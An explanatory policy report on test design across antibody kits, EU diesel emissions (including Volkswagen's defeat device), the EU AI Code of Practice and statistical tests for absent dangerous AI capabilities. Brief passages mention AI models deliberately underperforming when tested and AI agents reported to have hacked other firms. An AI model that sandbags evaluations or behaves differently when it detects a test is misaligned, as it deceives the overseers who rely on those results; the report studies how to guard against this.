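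- **Autobio**'s kit detected 28 of 30 positives overall, but only 15 of 30 for IgM. FDA revoked the authorisation in August because the kit was unlikely to be effective at detecting IgM, as reported in American Hospital Association's *FDA revokes authorization for antibody test* (2020).

Cellex's test was authorised before the May cutoffs, so its poor result is not evidence against the combined rule, but it does show the danger of relying only on the manufacturer's data.

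Some kits from established companies also scored lower when the government tested them. FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance* reports that Abbott's Architect kit detected all 88 positives in the data the agency reviewed, but the government laboratory found that it detected 27 out of 30. If the kit were equally sensitive on both sets of specimens, all three misses would occur in the smaller set only about 1.5% of the time, so a difference between the specimens seems more likely than chance. The two figures for Advaite's kit nearly agree, at 27 out of 30 and 52 out of 58. A systematic comparison is difficult because FDA's list repeats the government laboratory's result for several other kits.

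The government evaluated about 110 kits, and the results separate the authorised kits from the rest quite sharply. All but a handful of the roughly 70 kits without a current authorisation missed at least one cutoff. Six of the 38 authorised kits missed a cutoff on one panel and were evaluated on another. When the results from both panels were pooled, five of the six fell just short of an original cutoff, but all six met the looser criteria for larger samples. Pooling is a sensible way to allow a second attempt because the first result still counts.

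The government's panels left out infected people with no detectable antibodies, because laboratory staff had confirmed that every positive specimen contained both IgM and IgG. FDA told makers not to screen specimens with another antibody test, yet it did something similar in its own evaluation. This screening probably made the panels easier to pass than a fair sample of past patients, which makes the many failures more striking. FDA warns that the specimens were not randomly selected and that results from frozen serum and plasma may not carry over to finger-prick blood.

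### How many kits left the market

By 1 February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 kits from its public list, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert. A few months later, West and colleagues put the number of kits barred from distribution at 240. Only two of the removals they describe, Chembio's and Autobio's, involved revoking an authorisation.

These totals do not show how many kits were inaccurate. The trade magazine CLP lists three grounds for removal: serious performance problems, failure to apply for authorisation in time, and voluntary withdrawal by the maker. A company that expected to miss the cutoffs could avoid a formal rejection by not applying. Of the first five kits the government evaluated, two were withdrawn and one was removed.

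Removal also came too late for many buyers. FDA recommended that laboratories stop using the listed kits but did not order a recall, so kits already sold could stay in use. Shuren and Stenzel concluded that, before the next outbreak, the government should set up its own capacity to evaluate tests. Makers would then also have much less searching to do for specimens, and the difficulty of finding them was the main practical argument for keeping the minimum at 30.

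## Diesel cars: the same emissions limit under a wider test

A regulator can make a test much harder to pass by widening what it covers, without changing the limit. The European Union did this with diesel cars. Since 2014, its limit for new models has been 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre. These gases include nitrogen dioxide, a health hazard in city air. Until 2017, carmakers had to meet the limit only in a laboratory. Since then, they have also had to pass a road test, and emissions on the road have fallen sharply.

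### A test that every maker knew in advance

The old laboratory test was the New European Driving Cycle. A technician put the car on rollers and followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds, starting with a cold engine at about 23 °C. A fixed cycle makes results easy to compare, but carmakers also know exactly when the emissions controls have to work. Running those controls at full strength can use more fuel or exhaust-cleaning fluid and wear out parts, so carmakers had reason to turn them down at other times.

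Small changes to the official test pushed some cars' emissions well over the limit. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2016) tested cars that met the limit under the official procedure. Two of them emitted about 150 and 300 mg/km when the engine was already warm. Emissions reached 800 mg/km, ten times the limit, when the test was run at 15 °C instead of 23 °C or with a different pattern of speeds.

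A lower limit on the same cycle would have done little to reduce emissions. In *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars*, cars with a lean NOx trap, a common type of catalyst, averaged 40 mg/km on the old cycle, so the average one would have met a limit half as high. On a newer, more varied laboratory cycle they averaged 210 mg/km, and five of them emitted 7 to 15 times the limit.

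Emissions measured on the road were higher still. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimated in *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars* (2014) that diesels approved under the 80 mg/km limit emitted seven times that much on average. ICCT found that cars of the previous generation, which had a limit of 180 mg/km, emitted between just over 1 and 11 times their limit. The EU had cut its laboratory limit in stages by 84%, from 500 to 80 mg/km, but a car at seven times the new limit emitted 560 mg/km on the road.

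A few of the cars in the 2014 study did far better than the rest. ICCT concluded that the technology for clean diesels already existed and that carmakers needed a reason to use it outside the test.

### Volkswagen's software

On 18 September 2015, EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in certain diesel cars to detect emissions tests, which goes further than tuning a car to suit a known test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars (Yacobucci, 2015).

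Software of this kind is called a *defeat device*, and both American and European law already banned it. No result cutoff, however strict, could have caught it, because the test results were genuine. Repeating the official test would also have failed, because the software would have recognised it each time. (AI developers face a similar problem with models that may underperform when tested.) The regulator has to test under conditions that the product does not recognise as a test. Within a week, EPA wrote to all carmakers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015).

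It is harder to establish how many other makers did the same. ICCT later reviewed 1,400 controlled tests by government authorities on diesels made before the road test. Emissions exceeded a level it called "suspicious" in 85% of tests on the older generation and 77% on the newer one. ICCT reads this as a sign that prohibited devices were likely. But it set the threshold itself, based on expected engine behaviour, and high emissions alone are not enough to tell whether a car detected the test or had controls that worked only in a narrow range of conditions.

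### The road test

The European Commission had been studying road tests since 2007, well before the scandal. In the *Real Driving Emissions* test, a portable analyser fixed to the car measures its exhaust in ordinary traffic. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) set the rules for a valid trip. The table includes a later limit on climbing, as summarised in *On-road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (Suarez-Bertoa, Astorga and colleagues, 2019).

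| Condition | Range for a valid test |
|---|---|
| Urban driving, up to 60 km/h | 29–44% of the distance, at least 16 km |
| Rural driving, 60–90 km/h | 23–43% of the distance, at least 16 km |
| Motorway driving, above 90 km/h | 23–43% of the distance, at least 16 km |
| Duration | 90–120 minutes |
| Temperature | 0 to 30 °C; "extended" range −7 to 35 °C |
| Altitude | Up to 700 m; "extended" range up to 1,300 m |
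| Total climb | Up to 1,200 m per 100 km |

For the first few years the cold limits were milder, at 3 °C for the normal range and −2 °C for the extended one. The 2016 rules also excluded cold-start emissions from the result, although the catalyst works poorly until it warms up. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017) included them and required some tests to begin with a warm engine because emissions after warm starts were also higher than expected.

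These are design requirements, but unlike the old cycle, they don't fix the exact trip. Two valid trips can differ in route, weather and traffic, and the car has to comply on both, so the maker has to control emissions across the whole range of conditions the test allows.

An approval test still samples only one trip. The European Commission acknowledged this and relied on further tests of cars already in use. Makers also had to ensure that independent parties could test their cars. A car that exceeds the cutoff on a fifth of valid trips would pass one test 80% of the time but would pass all six of six independent tests only 26% of the time, and the maker cannot discard the bad results.

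The rules also limit how often the maker can repeat a test. Some exhaust filters and catalysts periodically clean themselves, which can raise emissions. If this happens during a test, the maker may void the result and repeat the test once. The emissions from the second test count even if the cleaning happens again.

### Wider coverage, looser cutoff

The 2016 regulation established the road test before there was a cutoff to go with it. In place of a number it had "tbd", and makers at first only had to measure and report. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) filled the gap a month later with a *conformity factor*, a multiplier applied to the laboratory limit:

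road cutoff = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

The first factor was 2.1, so a car could emit up to 168 mg/km on the road and pass. It still had to meet the 80 mg/km limit in the laboratory, on a new and more realistic cycle. The factor fell to 1.43 and then, in September 2023, to 1.1.

The factor combined an allowance for measurement, because a portable analyser is less accurate than laboratory equipment, with an allowance that gave makers time to "gradually adapt". The first cutoff exceeded the limit by 88 mg/km. If the later factor of 1.43 is taken as the measurement allowance, 34 mg/km of that excess was for measurement and the other 54 was to give makers time.

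The table shows the effect of the concession, starting from a car that emits 560 mg/km on the road, the average implied by the 2014 study. The last two columns assume, for illustration, that measurement error has a standard deviation of 16 mg/km.

| Conformity factor | Road cutoff (mg/km) | Cut needed from 560 mg/km | Car truly at 80 fails | Car truly at 120 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 | 70% | Almost never | 99.9% |
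| 1.43 | 114 | 80% | 2% | 36% |
| 1.1 | 88 | 84% | 31% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 80 | 86% | 50% | 0.6% |

Even the loosest factor, which allowed 168 mg/km on the road, required about four-fifths of the reduction that a strict 80 mg/km would have. For a car this dirty, most of the required reduction came from widening the test's coverage, and tightening the cutoff afterwards added comparatively little. Accepting a looser limit in exchange for a wider test would have been a bad trade if typical road emissions had already been below 168 mg/km, because the new test would then have changed nothing.

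The last two columns show that the regulator needs precise instruments to set a low factor without failing many cars that meet the limit. With this much measurement error, a factor of 1.1 would fail nearly a third of cars that are exactly at the limit.

A conformity factor also resolves measurement uncertainty in the maker's favour, whereas a confidence-bound rule resolves it against the maker. With the same measurement error, a maker that had to show with 95% confidence that its car was below 80 mg/km would need a reading of 54 mg/km or less. Unlike the widening limits for highly variable drugs, the factor is the same for every car, so an individual maker gains nothing by measuring badly, although makers as a group benefit if portable analysers improve slowly.

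Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor in court, as the European Commission (2019) recounts, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour. According to EU Monitor, the court held that the factor altered an essential element of the law, which only the EU's legislators could change. The court thus treated a looser cutoff on a new test as a change to the limit itself. The EU's highest court overturned the judgment in January 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, so it did not settle whether the factor changed the limit.

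Meanwhile, legislators argued over how long the allowance for measurement error should last. The European Parliament wanted to end it by September 2022, after which cars would have to meet the limit itself on the road (Council of the EU, 2020).

In a second trade of the same kind, the road test covers cold and mountainous conditions but applies a more lenient standard to them. When part of a trip takes place in the extended range of temperature or altitude, the tester divides the emissions from that part by a set factor before comparing the result with the cutoff.

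### Emissions before and after

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has measured 117 petrol and diesel cars on the road since 2015. Its *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports that most diesels approved without the road test emitted far more than their laboratory limits, in some cases several grams per kilometre. When driven within the required range, all of the roughly 90 cars approved with the road test met its cutoff, which was 168 or 114 mg/km depending on when they were approved. Some of them may still have exceeded 80 mg/km.

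Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues, at the same centre, published figures for individual models. On valid road trips, six diesels approved under the old cycle emitted between 33 and 569 mg/km, averaging 309, or 3.9 times the limit. Three diesels approved with the road test emitted between 57 and 119 mg/km, averaging 79. The highest emitter of the three, a Ford Focus, passed only because of the conformity factor and would have failed once the factor fell to 1.43.

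The samples are small, and the Volkswagen scandal may have made all carmakers more careful. But the laboratory limit was the same for both groups, so the limit cannot explain the difference. Two of the six cars with older approvals already emitted less than 80 mg/km on the road. Both dated from 2017, and their makers may have been preparing for the new test.

### Driving just outside the range

A maker could in principle tune a car to stay clean only within the range of conditions the test covers. Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues looked for this by driving the three newer diesels in ways that the rules exclude. In one set of tests they accelerated much harder. They also drove a route with too much motorway, and a hilly one with no motorway and too much climbing. The figures are in mg/km.

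| Car | Valid trips | Hard acceleration | Too much motorway | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peugeot 308 | 60 | 188 | 19 | 72 |
| Volvo XC40 | 57 | 319 | 34 | 51 |
| Ford Focus | 119 | 338 | 89 | Not tested |

Hard acceleration multiplied emissions by about three to six, while the other two routes made little difference or lowered them. The Peugeot also stayed within the 168 mg/km cutoff on Alpine roads at −5 to −7 °C, below the minimum temperature for its approval test. These results do not suggest that emissions controls switch off at every boundary of the test conditions.

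The rise under hard acceleration does not prove that makers exploited the rules either, since an engine produces more NOx when it works harder. But a Škoda Superb approved before the road test became compulsory emitted only 39 mg/km in the same hard driving, so the rise was not inevitable. The effect on total pollution depends on how often people drive like this. If the Volvo's owner drove this way for a tenth of the distance, the car's average would rise from 57 to 83 mg/km.

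The European Commission had a reason to exclude extreme driving. Its regulation on the conformity factor warned against biased driving intended to make a car pass or fail. Without an upper limit on acceleration, a hostile tester could fail almost any car. A lower limit is also needed, because a maker could otherwise pass by driving unusually gently.

### Euro 7: looking for changes in behaviour

The EU's next standards, Euro 7, began to apply to new models on 29 November 2026 and will cover all new cars a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) keeps the diesel NOx limit at 80 mg/km. Its main NOx changes concern what happens outside the official test.

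*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* describes two kinds of cheating that inspectors should look for. In "boundary detection", the car changes its behaviour when conditions fall outside the range the test covers, for example because the temperature is too low or the trip has lasted too long. In "test detection", it responds to signs of the test, such as extra pressure at the tailpipe, a recorder plugged into the diagnostic port, or an analyser that sets off the rear parking sensors.

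To find boundary detection, inspectors first run the official test to rule out a faulty car, then vary the conditions. The rules leave the list of variations open so that makers cannot predict it. Inspectors compare the results with thresholds based on technical considerations, rather than with the 80 mg/km limit, to identify a change in emissions that the maker has not documented. This avoids having to set a fair limit for every possible condition, but it leaves more to the inspectors' judgement than a fixed cutoff would.

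A car may sometimes have a legitimate reason to change how it controls emissions. In severe cold, for instance, it may have to stop injecting the fluid that its catalyst uses. Makers have had to declare such exceptions since 2016, but national authorities applied the rules differently, and the European Commission (2018) introduced a common format for the declarations. Under Euro 7, the maker must justify each exception that weakens the controls in conditions the tests do not cover. Its triggers must follow from the hardware's limits and may not be set to match the test's boundaries. The car must also signal when an exception is active, so an independent tester can check whether it explains a high reading.

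Euro 7 cars must also carry sensors that monitor their exhaust emissions in everyday use. If the sensors are accurate and secure, they will cover nearly all driving, including the hard acceleration that the road test leaves out. Carmakers would then have much less to gain from building cars that recognise when they are being tested.

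## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: rules for testing, with risk limits set by developers

The EU also regulates how AI developers test their most capable models, but sets no official limit on the results. The rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 (the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text). The chapter describes in some detail how developers should test for dangerous abilities, but lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

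### A voluntary code with legal weight

The Code describes one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that its chapter on these models would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

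Developers may sign the Code or show compliance in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. If a company doesn't sign, the Commission still draws on the Code when judging the company's alternative, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research group GovAI.

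The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission, through its AI Office, can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

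Under the code, the developer decides whether its model's risks are acceptable. It gives the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. Unlike a drug maker, the developer doesn't have to wait for approval, though the AI Office can intervene.

### What the chapter requires of a test

Most of the design requirements are in the chapter's Appendix 3. It requires evaluations to have *internal validity*, meaning the result is accurate for the test setting, and *external validity*, meaning the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Evaluations must also be reproducible, so that other researchers can get consistent results from the same data and methods.

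The appendix's strictest requirements concern elicitation. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques, such as fine-tuning, better tools and more computing time. They must minimise the risk that a test understates the model's abilities, including because the model deliberately underperforms (*sandbagging*). Their elicitation must at least match what likely misusers could do and how customers are expected to use the model. For example, if a criminal group could plausibly fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests, the developer must also test a version fine-tuned in that way.

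Like the EU's road test for cars, this requirement covers a range of conditions instead of fixing one procedure, and it can keep up as techniques improve. But it is hard to say when a developer has done enough. The chapter defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what developers of these models accept, so the standard will be lower if the whole industry puts too little effort into elicitation.

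The chapter describes attackers who might steal a model more exactly than people who might misuse one. Its security rules define the standard non-state attacker as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The evaluation rules leave the description of a likely misuser to the developer's own risk scenarios. If they also specified a team size, a period and a budget, a reviewer could check whether the developer's elicitation had matched them.

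Testing teams must have relevant expertise, adequate computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. This is the closest it comes to setting a minimum amount of testing, but it indicates little about how much a test can detect, since a team could spend the 20 days on 50 tasks or on 5,000.

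Developers must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one or they search early and find nobody qualified. If they find nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators cannot depend on the developer financially or be under its control, but the developer selects them. The American government's evaluation of antibody kits went further, because government laboratories tested the kits for the regulator on their own specimens.

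Developers have to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with how they ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. This makes it harder to repeat a test and hide the bad results, though the chapter does not ask developers to register their tests in advance. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a software fault spoiled half the runs, five samples would have a 97% chance of including a spoiled run, but only a 41% chance if it spoiled a tenth of them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 30 would raise the chance of catching the rarer fault to 96%.

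### Statistical power without a number

The chapter mentions sample size and power only in its glossary, which lists "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power as examples of how to demonstrate internal validity. The glossary doesn't specify a minimum sample size, a required level of power or an effect size.

The developer is therefore free to size its test for a large effect. Suppose an older model solves half the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities, and the developer tests whether a new model does better. It needs about 1,560 tasks per model to detect an improvement of 5 percentage points with 80% power at the 5% significance level, but only about 90 to detect one of 20 points.

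A practical rule would require developers to state the smallest difference each quantitative test could reliably detect. The AI Office could then see which reassuring results came from weak tests. A single minimum sample size for every evaluation would make little sense, because the chapter also covers open-ended testing by experts, human trials and simulations.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

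Measure 4.1, which deals with results, requires each developer to define *systemic risk tiers*, or levels of capability, for weapons risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer explains and justifies how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Reaching a tier does not necessarily prevent release, because the developer can respond with the safeguards that its own framework prescribes for that tier.

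Each developer sets its own tiers, which are cutoffs for test results. OpenAI, which signed the Code, had an April 2025 framework that placed a model in the "High" tier for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The developer still has to decide which test scores amount to meaningful help. Measure 4.1 does not specify the right cutoff, so if a model solves 40% of the tasks in a test, a developer whose tier begins at 35% would have to respond, while one whose tier begins at 60% would not.

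If a developer sets its risk tier high enough, even an excellent test will never affect its decision. The test is still useful to the AI Office, which sees the results and methods and can judge them by a stricter standard. The AI Office is then in roughly the same position as the regulator in the persuasion model, who sees the test's design and discounts a weak result. This works only if the AI Office has enough staff and is willing to disagree with the developer.

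The chapter also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose the tier begins at 50% and the model solves 40 of 100 tasks. The 95% upper confidence bound is about 49%, so the model stays below the tier. If it solved 20 of 50 tasks, the bound would be about 53%, and the developer would have to treat the tier as reached. If experts thought that better elicitation could add 15 percentage points, a model with a 40% score would reach the tier however many tasks the developer ran.

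A margin calculated this way would reward good test design, since a developer that put more work into elicitation could justify a smaller margin. But under the chapter, the margin only has to be "appropriate" for the risk, so the developer chooses its size as well.

Developers may also revise their tiers. They must record how and why they changed their framework, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A developer that raised a tier after seeing a bad result would therefore leave a record. But the chapter does not require developers to commit to their tiers before testing, whereas EMA requires the margins in drug trials to be set in advance.

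California takes a similar approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets them set the values. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but doesn't specify how large a test must be or what score a model may reach.

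### The "similarly safe" route

In one place, the chapter lets a comparison of scores change what a developer has to do. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk, the developer does not need external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. It may also skip publishing a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer no longer has to update the report every six months. It still has to do its own assessment of the model.

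A developer may use this route only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on all relevant light benchmarks, both of general ability and of the specific danger. The developer may ignore minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, but must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainties such as measurement error.

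Whether a noisy benchmark makes the route easier depends on how the developer turns those phrases into a calculation. Suppose the reference model's true score on a benchmark is 50% and the new model's is 55%. The table shows how often the new model would meet the condition under three possible rules. It uses a normal approximation and assumes each model answers its own random set of questions.

| Questions per model | Measured score is no higher | Score is not significantly higher (5% level) | 95% upper bound on the increase is zero or less |
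|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 83% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 8% | 59% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 28% | Under 0.01% |

Noise makes the more capable model more likely to pass under all three rules, but only slightly under the confidence-bound rule, which never passes it more than 5% of the time. The "not significantly higher" rule has the flaw that FDA's old power rule for generic drugs was meant to limit, and no minimum power is required here. Even if a model had to pass on each of five independent benchmarks of 100 questions, the more capable model would meet the "not significantly higher" rule on all five 38% of the time.

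Comparing the measured scores directly has the opposite problem when there are several benchmarks. A new model exactly as capable as the reference has about an even chance of passing each benchmark, and so only about a 3% chance of passing all five. This may be why the text allows for negligible errors and minor gains.

The confidence-bound rule best fits the requirement for a safety margin because it counts uncertainty against the developer. Under that rule, a longer benchmark also helps a model that is truly weaker. If the model can solve 45% of the questions, its chance of qualifying rises from 17% with 100 questions to 72% with 1,000. An equally capable model would still fail 95% of the time. The AI Office could fix this by allowing the bound to include a small, stated increase, much as the FDA allows generics to differ slightly from the original drug. Without such a figure, a developer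 could adopt the "not significantly higher" rule and argue that it had followed the text.

Even a long benchmark can fail to distinguish two models if both solve nearly every question, because their scores will match however much their abilities differ on harder problems. The chapter's rules on model evaluations apply to these benchmarks and should rule out careless elicitation. However, the developer benefits when the reference model scores high and the new model scores low, so it has a reason to work harder at eliciting the reference model's abilities. An explicit requirement to put equal effort into both would be useful.

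The developer also chooses the reference model. That model must have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code was published and the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The conditions do not expressly prevent a model that qualified as "similarly safe" from becoming the reference for the next one. If each new model were 2 points better than the one before, the fifth new model would be 10 points better than the original, although each step looked minor. Drug regulators face the same problem, known as biocreep.

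A developer's new flagship model will usually score higher than its earlier models, so the exemption probably matters most for smaller and cheaper versions. Repeating a full external evaluation for those might add little, and the exemption seems reasonable if the benchmarks are good.

### How much testing is proportionate?

EU law limits how much testing a regulator may demand. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, apply the legal principle of proportionality to AI tests. Staff of the AI Office are among the authors, writing in a personal capacity. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises the three steps:

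- **Suitability:** the evaluation must provide enough information about a specific risk.
- **Necessity:** there must be no less burdensome evaluation that provides comparable information.
- **Balancing:** the regulator weighs the information against the burden.

The burden of an evaluation includes computing costs, development work and disruption to a company's infrastructure or releases, according to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a post by Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. The paper asks researchers who develop evaluations to document both their effectiveness and their burden, so that regulators can compare them. Mougán and colleagues warn that without a way to judge proportionality, regulators could end up with rules that protect too little or burden companies too much.

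Under the necessity step, when two tests are about equally informative, the regulator should require the less burdensome one. A quick benchmark with little elicitation is less burdensome than a thorough evaluation, but it provides less information, so it is not a true alternative.

The principle is a good argument against one fixed sample size for all models, because the amount of testing needed depends on how close a model is to the limit. Suppose the limit is solving 50% of a set of tasks, and a developer must show with 95% confidence that its model is below it. A model that can solve 10% of such tasks has an 81% chance of passing an eight-task test, in which it may solve at most one task. A model that can solve 40% needs about 160 tasks for the same chance. A confidence-bound cutoff therefore automatically requires less testing for models further below the limit, just as FDA's 2008 limit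 let applicants with safer diabetes drugs run smaller trials.

This advantage depends on having a common limit. Without one, the AI Office cannot calculate how large a test should be and has to argue case by case over what is "adequate". The calculation also leaves out elicitation. A developer cannot conclude from a low score that elicitation was unnecessary, because poor elicitation may have caused the score. For weak models, the cost of elicitation therefore falls much less than the cost of running extra tasks.

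### Compliance and enforcement so far

Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Developers' evaluations remain hard to compare, at least for biological risks. In October 2026, GovAI found that companies used different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that the existing requirements gave them considerable discretion. It also found that evaluations had concentrated on the standard public versions of models and covered special access programmes for trusted users less consistently.

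GovAI recommends that developers report in a standard format how much their models help with biology, and link each capability threshold to a named response. The AI Office could then compare developers' cutoffs without setting its own. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) proposes a public taxonomy of developers' decisions, including what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing, but would not dictate those decisions. When to stop testing deserves particular attention, as it does in drug trials.

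Official guidance so far has dealt partly with who manages risk and who evaluates models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about outside evaluators' qualifications and independence.

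The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

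The AI Office has also been looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, although lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who argue that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

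The AI Office would need enough staff to check models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the Code's drafters had supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100. Suppose ten companies each release one model a year and the AI Office checks each model for the four main risks, making 40 checks. If each check took a team of three 20 business days, 36 people would need about four months and could do nothing else in that time. Spot checks on a few models seem feasible, but developers will still do most of the testing.

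## Automated tests for dangerous AI capabilities

To place its model below a risk tier, a developer needs evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Much of this evidence comes from automated tests, in which the model attempts tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and a program scores each attempt.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides testing into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a *proxy task* that resembles the dangerous activity or includes easier parts of it, gets the model to do as well as it can on the task, and extrapolates from the score to the real danger. Developers need a proxy because they can't test some dangers directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen,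 since a developer can't check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with the model's help.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success on one of these tasks proves the model can do at least that much. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also result from chance or poor testing by the developer.

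### From failed attempts to a claim of absence

Luck is the easiest of these problems to deal with. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The regulator or developer sets a threshold success rate, p₀, and the test presumes that the model succeeds at least that often. The developer has to reject this presumption by running n independent attempts and counting the successes, k. It can do so at the 5% level if a model with a success rate of exactly p₀ would have at most a 5% chance of producing k or fewer successes.

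This is the same confidence-bound cutoff, so it requires 59 attempts without a success for a threshold of 5%, and 299 for a threshold of 1%. An evaluation with 20 attempts cannot show that the rate is below 5%, because a model with a success rate of exactly 5% has a 36% chance of failing every attempt. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their own policy claims.

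A regulator could prevent developers from testing with too few samples by regulating either test design or test outcomes. A minimum sample size works if the rule also sets the threshold. A cutoff on the confidence bound makes the developer collect enough data without specifying a sample size. A cutoff on the observed score doesn't require enough data, since zero out of 20 and zero out of 2,000 give the same score.

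### Stopping early

Plans that fix the number of attempts in advance waste attempts when the answer becomes clear early. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore propose a *sequential probability ratio test*, in which evaluators check the evidence after each attempt and stop once it is strong enough to conclude that the capability is present or absent. They report the same guarantees as a fixed plan with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

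Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate and the developer expects the model's true rate to be about 1%. A score starts at 1, rises by 4.2% after each failed attempt and drops to a fifth of its value after each success. The developer may claim the capability is absent if the score reaches 20, and must give up if the score falls to 0.1. The developer can stop after 73 attempts if the model never succeeds, 113 if it succeeds once and 153 if it succeeds twice. A model at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing.

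A model with a true rate of 1% passes 94% of the time, and the test takes about 108 attempts on average. A fixed plan that gives the model nearly the same chance of passing needs 153 attempts. The saving matters little for short questions but could be substantial for long tasks that are expensive to run and score. The developer must commit to the scoring rule beforehand and count every attempt.

### Testing for many capabilities

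The more dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, the more likely it is to wrongly clear the model on at least one. If a model has 20 such capabilities at exactly the threshold rate, and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each test may wrongly clear the model at most 0.25% of the time. For a threshold rate of 5%, this raises the minimum number of clean attempts needed per test from 59 to 117. The Simes correction is less strict when several results are strong, because it compares only the smallest p-value with 0.25% and allows 0.5% for the second smallest, 0.75% for the third, and so on.

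A developer needs to correct for multiple testing if it publishes a separate verdict on each capability, or if it tests many capabilities and advertises the best results. No correction is needed if a model passes only when it is cleared on all 20 capabilities, because a model with even one of them then has at most a 5% chance of passing. The same applies to generic drugs, which must pass at both the upper and the lower limit.

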